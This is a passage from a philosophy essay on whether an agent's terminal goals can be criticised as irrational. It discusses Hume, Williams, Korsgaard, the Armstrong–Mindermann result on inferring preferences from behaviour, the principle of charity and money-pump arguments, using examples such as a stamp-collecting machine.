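Delay is not always incoherent either. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz describes deciding two weeks ahead to visit a friend in Covent Garden. Two hours before the visit, he still hasn't decided whether to take the bus, the underground or a taxi, and he doesn't need to yet. He also imagines a smoker who has tried and failed to give up. The smoker now thinks the only plan that will work is to stop all at once, but he is still building up the resolve to try it. Raz says the smoker is not irrational, or not yet. The definition allows for this if the smoker believes he can form the intention next week and still succeed. If he knew this was his last chance, he would be in the same position as the man on the windowsill.

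### What incoherent people are required to do

Suppose that a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. It would be incoherent for him to keep both this intention and this belief without intending the murder. Philosophers disagree about what follows, and the disagreement turns on how much of the sentence the word "requires" governs, which they call its scope:

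- Narrow scope: if the ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending the murder, then rationality requires him to intend the murder.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if the ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending the murder, he intends the murder.

On the narrow reading, the ruler can comply only by intending to kill. If people ought to do what rationality requires, he ought to intend a murder simply because he has decided to keep his throne. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", because the ruler seems to create a justification out of nothing. On the wide reading, he only has to avoid a combination of attitudes, so he can intend to kill, give up the intention to stay in power, or revise his belief that the killing is necessary.

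Broome accepts the wide reading of the requirement. He thinks it incredible that people could give themselves a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it, since the end "may be pointless, stupid or harmful". He compares inferring the narrow reading from the wide one to a well-known fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Carl is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but it does not follow that if Carl is a bachelor, he is necessarily unmarried, since he could have married last year.

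Raz also denies that the ruler's intention gives him a reason to kill, but he doubts that the wide reading avoids that result. If the ruler has a reason to avoid the incoherent combination, and killing is one way to do so, then he seems to have some reason to kill. Broome answers with a case in which someone has good reason not to feel hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch on the table would prevent the hunger, and so would suicide, but Broome holds that the person has no reason at all to commit suicide. Raz replies that there may be such a reason, and that it sounds absurd to mention it only because the reasons against suicide are overwhelming. In his own view, a person can be incoherent without going against any reason. The incoherent person is functioning badly as an agent, just as a broken tool is defective even if someone was going to use it for a burglary.

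The wide reading fits the ordinary criticism of the ruler better, because pointing out his incoherence doesn't amount to advising him to commit murder. But even on this reading, the three ways he could become coherent are not equally good. If he persuades himself, against plain evidence, that his rival is harmless, he believes what suits him, as Clifford's shipowner did about his ship, and a critic can condemn that by the standards for belief. If he calmly arranges the murder instead, he is as coherent as the madman who presses the button, and a critic needs some further standard to condemn him.

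Some actions serve a goal without being a means to it. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan describes someone who intends to respect another person's privacy and so decides to knock and wait for an answer before entering her room. Knocking is how he respects her privacy on that occasion, not a way of causing respect for it later. Someone who burst into ten strangers' bedrooms to hand out leaflets about privacy might increase respect for privacy overall, but would still have failed to respect it. Sylvan concludes that much of what philosophers classify as reasoning about means is reasoning about what a value requires, and that instrumental rationality explains much less than they suppose. Even if that is right, the intruder has acted badly by the standard of something he claims to care about. So the claim that stupid actions defeat the agent's own goals has to cover actions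 that betray a goal as well as actions that fail to achieve one.

### Working out what an agent wants

All these criticisms depend on knowing what the agent wants, which observers usually have to infer from what the agent does. But any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the agent did and 0 to doing anything else. By that function, Carl is getting what he wants as he shivers in the snow, and so is the man who stays on the windowsill. If observers could identify an agent's goals only by fitting a utility function to the agent's behaviour, no action could be stupid. An action can defeat a goal only if something other than that action helps determine what the goal is.

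Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation would not solve the problem. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program is designed to infer what people want from what they do. They represent a person by two components. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, which fixes what the person will do in every situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. A pair of planner and reward function fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

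Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's whole policy and can predict the person perfectly. Even then, every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that policy. They prove this by choosing a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Suppose Carl's policy includes going out without a coat whenever he sees snow. All of the following pairs of planner and reward function fit his policy.

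- **Ordinary:** Carl wants to be warm, and his planner misreads snow as a sign of warm weather.
- **Indifferent:** Carl's reward is 0 whatever he does, and his planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- **Greedy:** Carl's reward is 1 for whatever his policy has him do in each situation and 0 for anything else, and his planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **Anti-greedy:** Carl's reward is −1 for whatever his policy has him do and 0 for anything else, and his planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
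- **Reversed:** Carl wants the exact opposite of what he wants in the ordinary pair, and his planner handles every reward function as the ordinary planner would handle its opposite.

Carl is perfectly rational under the greedy pair and fails at every step under the anti-greedy pair. Further observation could not show which pair is correct, because both imply the same behaviour in every possible situation.

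When several theories fit the same data, scientists often follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Any program that outputs a fitting pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, which applies the planner to the reward function. A program that outputs the policy needs only another short addition to output the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair. So none of these three pairs can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The reversed pair is about as simple as the ordinary one, because a programmer can turn either into the other by adding two minus signs.

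These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the ordinary pair had a one-character name and all the others took pages, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages in which the basic steps are short. They also argue, as a conjecture, that the ordinary pair is more complex than the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy ones, because a realistic planner for a human would have to contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the planner would have to reproduce the exact size of that effect for each product. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might help rule out some of the strange pairs. It still could not show whether Carl wants to be warm or cold, since that part of the argument depends only on the reversed pair.

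In practice, programs that infer preferences rely on stronger assumptions. A common one is that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose better options over worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This assumption fails for people who keep making the same mistake. Given hundreds of observations of Raz's smoker lighting up, such a program would infer that he wants to smoke, even though he wants to stop.

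Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how they reason, which observation cannot supply. Since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is. The comparison is loose, because what Carl wants is a fact about him, not a claim about what he ought to do. Their result also applies only to inferring goals from behaviour. Two agents with the same policy could work differently inside. An engineer who wrote a machine's goal into its program would not need to guess the goal from its behaviour, but nobody can yet read a person's goals from their brain.

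### Charity in interpretation

Philosophers had met a similar problem in explaining how people understand one another. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), the American philosopher Donald Davidson considered how someone could come to understand speakers of a wholly unfamiliar language. The interpreter can't tell what their words mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what their words mean. Davidson's answer was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He thought this assumption was necessary, because if an interpreter could find no largely coherent pattern of thought in a creature's behaviour, there would be no grounds for saying that it had beliefs or desires at all.

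David Lewis replied in 1974, in a paper with the same title, and applied charity to desires as well as beliefs. He argued that an interpreter should credit people with the beliefs and desires the interpreter thinks they ought to have, or those the interpreter would have had with the same upbringing and experience. He added a separate principle that these beliefs and desires should, as far as possible, make the person's behaviour rational.

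Charity gives an interpreter grounds to reject all the strange versions of Carl. The indifferent one wants nothing, so he has no goals to interpret. The anti-greedy one always does what he least wants, and the reversed one plans against his own wishes in everything he does, so neither has the largely coherent pattern of thought that Davidson required. The greedy one is harder to reject, because he is perfectly consistent and never makes a mistake. An interpreter who assumed only that people are rational would have to prefer him to the ordinary Carl, who is wrong about snow. But the greedy Carl wants to go coatless in snow, take an umbrella in rain and complain of the cold when he gets home, each for its own sake, and someone with Carl's upbringing is unlikely to want such an arbitrary collection of things. Lewis's form of charity takes this into account, so it gives the interpreter a reason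 to prefer a Carl who wants to be warm and sometimes gets things wrong.

With that assumption, further evidence becomes useful again. If Carl hurries home for his coat and dresses warmly the next day, he probably wanted to be warm all along. The usual guess about the goal of the villager who always took the nickel turned out to be wrong, because his own explanation made better sense of what he did. Without charity, his explanation would only have been more behaviour to interpret.

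Charitable interpretation can also go wrong. An interpreter who is too eager to see people as rational will invent an odd goal to excuse every blunder, while one who is too confident that everyone wants the usual things will treat unusual people as fools, as the townspeople did. Judgements about other people's reasoning also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Davidson and Lewis explain how people attribute goals to others, but their accounts do not guarantee that those attributions are correct.

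Someone who thinks that terminal goals can be judged might find support in Lewis's principle, since his interpreter must have a view about what people ought to want before finding out what they want. Miles could reply that the interpreter needs only a view about what people are likely to want. Most humans do not want to fill the world with stamps, so it is reasonable to doubt that any particular human does. But the interpreter should drop that doubt if an agent pursues stamps skilfully in every situation, gives up everything else for them and has no further use for them once it has them. An interpreter who then concludes that the agent wants stamps for their own sake has identified its goal without yet criticising it.

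## The view that terminal goals cannot be judged

Miles takes the Humean view, that terminal goals as such are neither rational nor irrational, when he says that nothing remains to judge them against. Sylvan notes that philosophers once commonly thought practical rationality was entirely instrumental, which would leave terminal goals outside it, though many now disagree. Donald Hubin, who defends the view, observes in *What's Special about Humeanism* (1999) that even most of its opponents argue as if they had the burden of proof. Several arguments support the view, but some establish less than they seem to.

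### Reason and passion

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason does not compete with passion to control what people do, contrary to common belief. By "passion" he meant desires as well as emotions. A merchant who wants to pay his debts adds up his accounts to find out how much he owes, but knowing the sum would not move him to pay if he did not care about the debt. Reasoning can show people what causes what, but this makes no difference to someone who is indifferent to both the causes and the effects. Hume thought that only an impulse can resist another impulse, and that reason cannot produce one by itself, so he concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions".

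That is a claim about what moves people. His claim that passions cannot be irrational rests on a separate argument:

1. Only something that represents the world, and so can be true or false, can be contrary to reason.
2. Passions do not represent anything.
3. Therefore passions cannot be contrary to reason.

Hume supported the second premise by saying that his anger no more refers to anything than his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall does. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger, to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is the lesser good.

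The comparison with height is poor, because anger is usually about something and height is not. But a Humean can drop the comparison and keep the conclusion. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the detective's notes. Beliefs are like the notes, and desires are like the list. A desire can therefore be about something, such as butter or world peace, without being false when the world doesn't match it.

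The first premise is harder to defend. Hume relied on a definition of reason as the discovery of truth and falsehood. But the man on the windowsill of the burning hotel has no false beliefs. His fault is that his intentions don't fit what he knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case against Hume, along with the converse case of a driver who wants to reach Memphis and stays on Interstate 95 north because he falsely believes it will take him there. The driver is mistaken about the road, but his intentions are coherent with his beliefs.

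Hume has to say either that nobody could behave like the man on the windowsill or that such a man is not irrational. Most modern Humeans reject both claims. They think people who fail to take the means to their own goals are irrational, so they accept that reason can criticise an intention even though intentions are neither true nor false. They therefore can't exempt terminal goals from such criticism merely because those goals are also neither true nor false.

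### The regress of goals

Another argument avoids the question of what passions represent. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined asking a man why he takes exercise. The man wants to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If someone asks why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Every such chain has to stop somewhere, and it stops at something the person wants for its own sake. The case against judging terminal goals can then run as follows:

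1. To judge a goal is to measure it against some standard.
2. The standard is either another of the agent's goals or something else.
3. If it is another of the agent's goals, the critic is judging the first goal as a means, and so as an instrumental goal.
4. If it is something else, the agent need not care about it.
5. Therefore no standard that the agent has to care about applies to terminal goals as such.

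Suppose a critic tells the stamp-collecting machine that stamps will not make it happy. If it wanted stamps only for the sake of happiness, it would have chosen a bad means. Otherwise, it can agree with the critic and carry on collecting.

The third step is too quick. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, describes Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. Achieving this would take so much effort that she would have to give up everything else she wants, and she knows her attempts are hopeless. As long as she has the goal, she keeps spending time on it. She could achieve more of her other goals if she could stop wanting this one, so they give her a reason to get rid of it, even though she still wants the relationship for its own sake. Hubin accepts this and remains a Humean, because the criticism concerns how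 the desire affects her other goals. He denies only that a terminal goal can be irrational in itself.

The argument depends more on its fourth step, where "need not care" is ambiguous. It could mean that an agent can be unmoved by a standard, which is certainly true. But if Carl did not care about evidence, his belief that the snowy day was warm would still go against it. The phrase could instead mean that the agent makes no mistake by ignoring the standard. The Humean's opponents deny exactly that, and the argument has given them no reason to accept it.

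A Humean can answer with Philippa Foot's point that the rules of etiquette, or of a club, apply to people whatever they want but may give them no reason to comply. Perhaps a standard that condemned the machine's goal would likewise apply to the machine without giving it a reason to comply. But to establish that terminal goals cannot be judged, the Humean would have to show that every standard independent of the agent's goals resembles etiquette in this way. Otherwise, the regress proves only that nobody can judge a terminal goal as a means, which follows from the definition of "terminal".

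### From "is" to "ought"

In the part of the *Treatise* called *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume complained that the moral writers he had read would begin by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, then suddenly use "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he thought they should explain where it came from.

Suppose someone argues that it is snowing, that people get cold in snow without a coat, and that Anna therefore ought to put on her coat. The same facts hold for Ben, who has just come out of the sauna, but he ought to leave his coat at home. The argument about Anna depends on an unstated premise that she ought to keep warm. If we add that very cold people can freeze to death, the argument then needs the premise that she ought to stay alive. Likewise, no list of facts about stamps entails that a machine ought not to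 want them.

The logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that Hume's claim needs careful wording. From the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. This conclusion contains an "ought" but gives no guidance about what to do, so a Humean can say that facts alone never entail an "ought" that guides action.

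Even so, the gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't put terminal goals beyond criticism. A critic can add a premise that already contains an "ought", such as that nobody ought to want pointless suffering. This premise isn't false just because it can't be derived from facts alone. To rule out such a premise, the Humean has to claim that only an agent's own goals can supply the missing "ought".

That claim also faces the is–ought gap. Anna wants to keep warm, and she will do so only if she wears a coat. These facts imply nothing about what she ought to do unless people ought to take the means to their goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers therefore argue that an "ought" that depends on someone's goals needs explaining as much as a moral one does, and may be no easier to fit into a scientific picture of the world. Neither the is–ought gap nor the regress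 shows that standards for an agent must come from that agent's goals, so the Humean still needs an argument for this.

### Reasons and existing motives

Bernard Williams tried to supply such an argument in "Internal and External Reasons" (reprinted with a postscript in Millgram, 2001, *Varieties of practical reasoning*). His example was Owen Wingrave, a young man in a Henry James story. Owen's family tell him that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he has no wish to join and hates everything about military life. Williams asked what the family could mean, if not that joining would serve something Owen cared about.

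Williams reasoned that if there is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for Owen to enlist for that reason. The reason would then help explain why he enlisted, which it could do only by moving him. The family must therefore mean that Owen would be moved if he deliberated properly. But Williams thought that deliberation has to start from motives a person already has, so if Owen could not become motivated to enlist by deliberating soundly from his present motives, he has no reason to enlist. The philosopher Phil Clark quotes David Velleman's summary that a reason must be able to engage a motive that the agent has or could reach by sound deliberation.

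Williams counted loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects among a person's motives, as well as cravings. Deliberation could involve vividly imagining an outcome or working out what would make an evening entertaining, as well as looking for means. It could also correct false beliefs, so the woman who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. Owen might find on reflection that he cared about his family's traditions after all, and so had a reason to enlist that he had not noticed.

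The weak point in Williams's argument is the claim that deliberation must start from a person's existing motives. Many of his opponents agree that a reason must be able to move someone who deliberates well. But this requirement rules out reasons independent of existing motives only if good deliberation can never produce a wholly new motive. Christine Korsgaard replied in 1986 that the requirement does not establish this limit on what reason can do. John McDowell argued that someone might come to appreciate a reason through something more like conversion than deliberation, and might then see that the reason had applied to them all along.

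Even if Williams is right, we can still criticize people who have no reason to change. He considered a man who treats his wife badly and would go on doing so however well he deliberated. Williams was willing to call this man selfish or brutal, but not to say that he had a reason to change. By the same account, the madman who wants a nuclear war could be monstrous without having any reason not to start one.

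### The tortoise

Others have tried to show that instrumental reasons have a special status. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, notes that almost everyone accepts without argument that you have a reason to do what would serve your goal, while many philosophers want an argument before they accept that people have reason to be moral. James Dreier defended treating the two differently in another chapter of Millgram's collection, using a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895.

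In Carroll's story, a tortoise tells Achilles that he accepts two premises, (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but not the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles could then add that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, but the tortoise would grant that too, and so on for ever. The tortoise has all the premises he needs but will not draw the inference.

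Dreier's practical version concerns the rule that if you desire something and believe that a certain action will bring it about, you ought to perform that action. Suppose that Dora, who wants to stay warm but leaves her coat behind, never applies this rule to anything she wants. A friend tries to help by giving her one more desire, to follow the rule. She knows that she could satisfy this desire by putting on her coat. But this is just another end and another means, and since she does not reason from ends to means, she still leaves the coat behind.

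If someone doubts a moral rule, a friend may be able to show her that following it serves something she wants. Nobody can persuade Dora to accept the means–end rule this way, because such an argument would move her only if she already followed the rule. Dreier inferred that nobody can respond to reasons without accepting the means–end rule, and concluded that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

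The puzzle shows that adding another desire would not help Dora, but Dreier's conclusion does not follow. People have to understand some language before anyone can advise them, yet most good advice is not about language. In the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people may need the ability to reason about means in order to have reasons at all, even if that ability does not determine what they have reason to do.

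The entry also draws on Jollimore for an objection based on belief. The tortoise may have good reason to believe the two sides are equal, either because he has good reason to accept the premises or because the evidence supports it. He still has that reason even though he won't draw the inference. If the same is true of action, people could have reasons they are incapable of responding to, including reasons to want different things.

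In his notes, Jollimore adds that formal methods of reasoning need material that some other method must provide. Logic needs premises, and people get many of them through observation. Carroll's puzzle gives no grounds for thinking that observation provides no reasons for belief. Jollimore also considers someone who refuses to accept what scientific evidence shows. It may be fair to call this person unreasonable, but Jollimore thinks it would be a stretch to call the refusal irrational, and he suggests that people could regard moral reasons in the same way. On that view, the madman would be as consistent as the Humean says, but his goal would still be open to criticism.

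Peter Railton drew a more modest lesson from the same puzzle. He argued that anyone who asks "Why should I be practically rational?" is asking whether being rational would serve her ends, which shows that she is already committed to instrumental rationality. This commitment cannot be one more end that she is free to drop, or the regress would start again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the commitment might instead be a capacity she exercises on her ends. Citing Ralph Wedgwood, it adds that someone who already has a capacity can still ask why she should exercise it. The same reply counts against Dreier. Even if people have to reason about means to respond to reasons, it is still fair to ask what makes that reasoning authoritative.

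### Why odd goals look stupid

Humeans can allow some criticism of terminal goals. Hume accepted that people can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work. He gave the example of longing for a fruit until someone convinces him that it doesn't taste good. Terminal goals can depend on beliefs too. A man might treasure an old watch for its own sake because he thinks his grandfather carried it through a war, then stop caring about it when he learns that a dealer invented the story. Even in such cases, Hume insisted that, strictly speaking, the belief is at fault and not the passion.

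This concession does not apply to the madman, who knows exactly what a nuclear war is. Humeans need another explanation for why people are so sure that something is wrong with his goal. Hume thought that calm desires, such as love of life and kindness to children, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. In his view, someone who feels that reason forbids destroying the world to avoid a scratch is feeling a calm benevolence. Miles gives a similar explanation for why stamp collecting looks stupid, which is that people judge it as a means to human goals. The machine could make the same mistake about humans and judge their goals stupid because they produce hardly any stamps.

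This explains a good deal, including why people struggle to say what is stupid about an odd goal without mentioning happiness, friendship or something else they want. But people don't find every useless goal stupid. Many who would never spend an evening on chess problems can still see why someone else might. A Humean could say that they recognise in chess something they do want for its own sake, such as mastery or beauty. That is plausible, but the explanation becomes hard to test if it has to cover every pursuit that people respect without sharing.

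Hubin discusses a stranger case from Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. Quinn could not see how this would give him even a weak reason to turn one on. His objection was that the state did nothing to justify the behaviour even from the point of view of the person in it, not that the radios would be useless to other people.

Hubin answers that a disposition alone is not a terminal goal. Some people are disposed to fall asleep at department meetings, but nobody thinks they value it. If the man with the radios also enjoyed turning them on and regretted the ones he missed, Hubin would be more willing to say that he had a reason to do it. Hubin suspects that Quinn would still have been unconvinced, and Derek Parfit's better-known examples of bizarre desires raise the same doubt. Here the two sides rely on opposite intuitions, and explaining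 one side's intuition psychologically does not show that the intuition is wrong.

### Whether any standard remains for means

People often cite Hume in support of the view that actions can be stupid but terminal goals can't be. However, his argument about truth and falsehood applies to actions as well as passions. He thought that someone who chooses a hopeless means has a false belief about what will work, and that only the belief is contrary to reason. He even denied that it is contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers therefore read him as a sceptic about all practical reason, though Kieran Setiya has argued against this reading. If the sceptical reading is right, Hume's view does not support the idea that people ought to take the means to their goals.

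Modern Humeans usually want to keep that idea, but critics doubt that they are entitled to it. Korsgaard, for instance, argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone. On this view, a goal gives us a reason to take the means to it only if there is a reason to pursue the goal. If there are no reasons to pursue terminal goals, they seem to give us no reason to take the means to them.

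Hubin replies with an analogy from the philosophy of law. A by-law is valid because some more basic law authorises it, and that law may be valid because of a constitution. The chain has to end at a most basic rule. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought that lawyers must presuppose that this rule is valid. H. L. A. Hart thought it was confused to ask whether the rule is valid. In his view, the rule sets the test for validity and people simply accept it, so it is neither valid nor invalid itself. He compared it to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. It made no sense to ask whether the bar was correct, because the bar was the standard for judging whether measurements in metres were correct.

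For Hubin, terminal goals are like Hart's basic rule. They are brute facts about an agent's psychology, and for an action to be rationally advisable is simply for it to be suitably related to those facts. An action can therefore be rationally advisable even if no reason supports the goal it serves. But rational advisability in this sense counts for little on its own. Hubin says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. He also accepts that people can evaluate actions from points of view other than the agent's, as long as they don't call the result a judgement of rational advisability. An opponent could agree with nearly all of this and still call some terminal goals stupid from one of those other points of view. The disagreement would then be partly about which kinds of criticism should be called "rational".

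Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, goes further and denies that there is any rational requirement about means. He sets two conditions for such a requirement. It must be possible to violate, and anyone who reasons must be able to see that it is fair to expect. A requirement to pursue whatever one desires fails the second condition. If someone values world peace but believes that achieving it requires slaughtering half the world's population, it is not fair to expect him either to start killing or to stop valuing peace. After several revisions, Finlay arrives at a requirement that does seem fair: either intend what you believe is necessary for the end you intend, or give up intending that end.

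He then argues that nobody can disobey it. Suppose a woman intends to spot a kitten on a dark floor and believes that she must turn on the light to do so. Intending an end means aiming to do whatever it takes to achieve it, so she also intends to turn on the light. She knows that the light will startle her fish, but she doesn't intend that, because startling the fish doesn't help her see the kitten. If she still believes that she needs the light but doesn't intend to turn it on, she no longer intends to spot the kitten, although she may still wish she could.

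Finlay treats the usual examples of incoherence in the same way. A smoker who intends to quit can have another cigarette without being incoherent, because he could still quit tomorrow. If he has resolved never to smoke again, starting now, Finlay says he can't imagine the smoker lighting up while he still has that intention. The smoker must have dropped or quietly changed it. On this account, the man on the windowsill still wishes to survive but no longer intends to.

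That is a believable description of people overcome by terror or craving. It fits Brunero's Alice less well. She intends to pass a test but forgets to form an intention to study. Finlay says such lapses look like failures of memory, and perhaps people do not really intend an end while they have forgotten it. But Alice has not forgotten the test. Finlay would have to say either that she intends to study without having decided to or that she no longer intends to pass, and nothing in the story supports either claim.

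Finlay keeps the ordinary use of "ought" by making it relative to an end. Someone watching a crime documentary can say that the murderer should have used a gun, which judges the murder by the murderer's aims without approving of it. Similarly, when people call an action irrational, they often judge it by the agent's more stable desires. A footballer who commits a foul in a rage and loses his team the match has acted irrationally in this sense. So has Dora, if she has a settled wish to be warm and leaves her coat behind on a passing impulse, although she has done nothing wrong when judged by the impulse alone.

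## The view that terminal goals can be judged by how they fit together

Defenders of the coherence view hold that a terminal goal can be irrational because it does not fit with the agent's other goals, or because the agent would stop wanting it after learning more. Their criticism is similar to criticising a footballer who fouls in a rage for acting against what he wants the rest of the time, which requires no standard outside him. Like Humeans, they do not need to claim that anything is worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants. But they think an agent's own goals and knowledge are enough to criticise some terminal goals. How many they can criticise depends on what counts as fitting together, and decision theorists give the least demanding answer.

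### Consistent preferences

The calculation about Anna's coat began with numbers for how much she disliked being cold. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how such numbers can be derived from preferences. They considered an agent's preferences among options that include lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Modern versions of their theorem usually have four axioms:

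- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, the agent also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to one with the same chance of B, provided that both lotteries otherwise lead to the same thing.

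According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function gives a higher expected utility to whichever option the agent prefers, and equal expected utilities to options the agent is indifferent between. This function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

Suppose Miles's stamp-collecting machine is indifferent between 500 stamps for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of 1,000 stamps and a 30 per cent chance of none. If 1,000 stamps have a utility of 1 and no stamps a utility of 0, then 500 stamps have a utility of 0.7. An even chance of 1,000 or 500 stamps has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so the machine must prefer it to an 80 per cent chance of 1,000 stamps with nothing otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.8. The machine does not have to do this calculation, but if its preferences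 satisfy the axioms, they will agree with the result.

Many people break the independence axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, to avoid the risk of getting nothing. But the same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since both carry that risk. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that $1 million has more than half the utility of $3 million and the second implies that it has less than half, so no utility function can represent both.

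These preferences do not seem stupid. The theorem shows only what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms, so it does not prove that the preferences are stupid. Someone who thinks rational agents must satisfy the axioms needs a further argument.

### Money pumps

The usual argument is that a trader could take money from anyone who breaks the axioms. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three.

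Suppose she has cup C, and a trader offers her a series of swaps for a dollar each.

| Swap | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| C for B | They taste the same, and B has less sugar | $1 |
| B for A | They taste the same, and A has less sugar | $2 |
| A for C | C tastes sweeter | $3 |

She ends up with the cup she started with but has three dollars less, although the trader never lied to her. If she thinks a dollar is too much, the trader can charge a cent. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the assumption that anyone who really prefers one thing to another would give up some amount, however small, to get the one they prefer.

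A common objection is that she could foresee the trap. Suppose she knows the trader will make these three offers in order and stop as soon as she refuses one. She can work out that if she held A, she would pay to swap it for C. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with C and three dollars poorer, while refusing it would leave her with B and one dollar poorer. She prefers B, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has paid a dollar for a cup she prefers to her original one, and nobody has exploited her.

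The trader can get around this by changing the offers. This time she starts with cup A and knows all the offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the dealing. The trader first offers to make no more offers if she pays a cent. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that too, she can swap A for C. She knows she would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept B. So refusing the first offer would get her B. She would rather keep A and be a cent poorer, so she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

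Earlier versions of this trap assumed that the agent would go on trusting her own rationality even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids that assumption by using decisions in which the choice foresight recommends always ends the trading. Paying the cent is the coffee drinker's best choice given her preferences, so the argument is against those preferences.

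She might instead resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and then stick to her plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that refusing the last offer would mean acting against her own preference, since she would keep A while preferring C. If making the plan had changed that preference, she would have escaped only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument recommends. She could also say that she cares about sticking to her plans, so keeping A as planned is a different outcome from merely keeping A. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake once the plan no longer serves a purpose. This answer criticises what she wants, and *Money-Pump Arguments* acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory.

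Another objection is that money pumps can be built against reasonable preferences too, such as preferring more money to less. Suppose a trader offers someone more and more money in an endless series of offers, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a fee. A person who prefers more money to less might seem bound to accept every offer and end up poorer. But rationality cannot require accepting them all, because a person who foresaw doing so would refuse the first one.

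Some critics doubt that exploitation has much to do with irrationality, since most people will never meet such a trader. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that objections parallel to the old ones apply to a newer version of the argument, which does not spread the choices out over time. A simpler complaint against the coffee drinker, which needs no trader, is that whichever of the three cups she picks, she would rather have one of the others.

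This complaint is about how she balances wanting less sugar against wanting a sweeter drink, not about either desire. She could correct the fault by always choosing one lump or always choosing three. The other axioms leave just as much freedom. Even Hume's example of preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger need not break any of them. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) uses the name "moderate Humeanism" for the view that preferences may have any content as long as they are consistent.

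### Maurice's holidays

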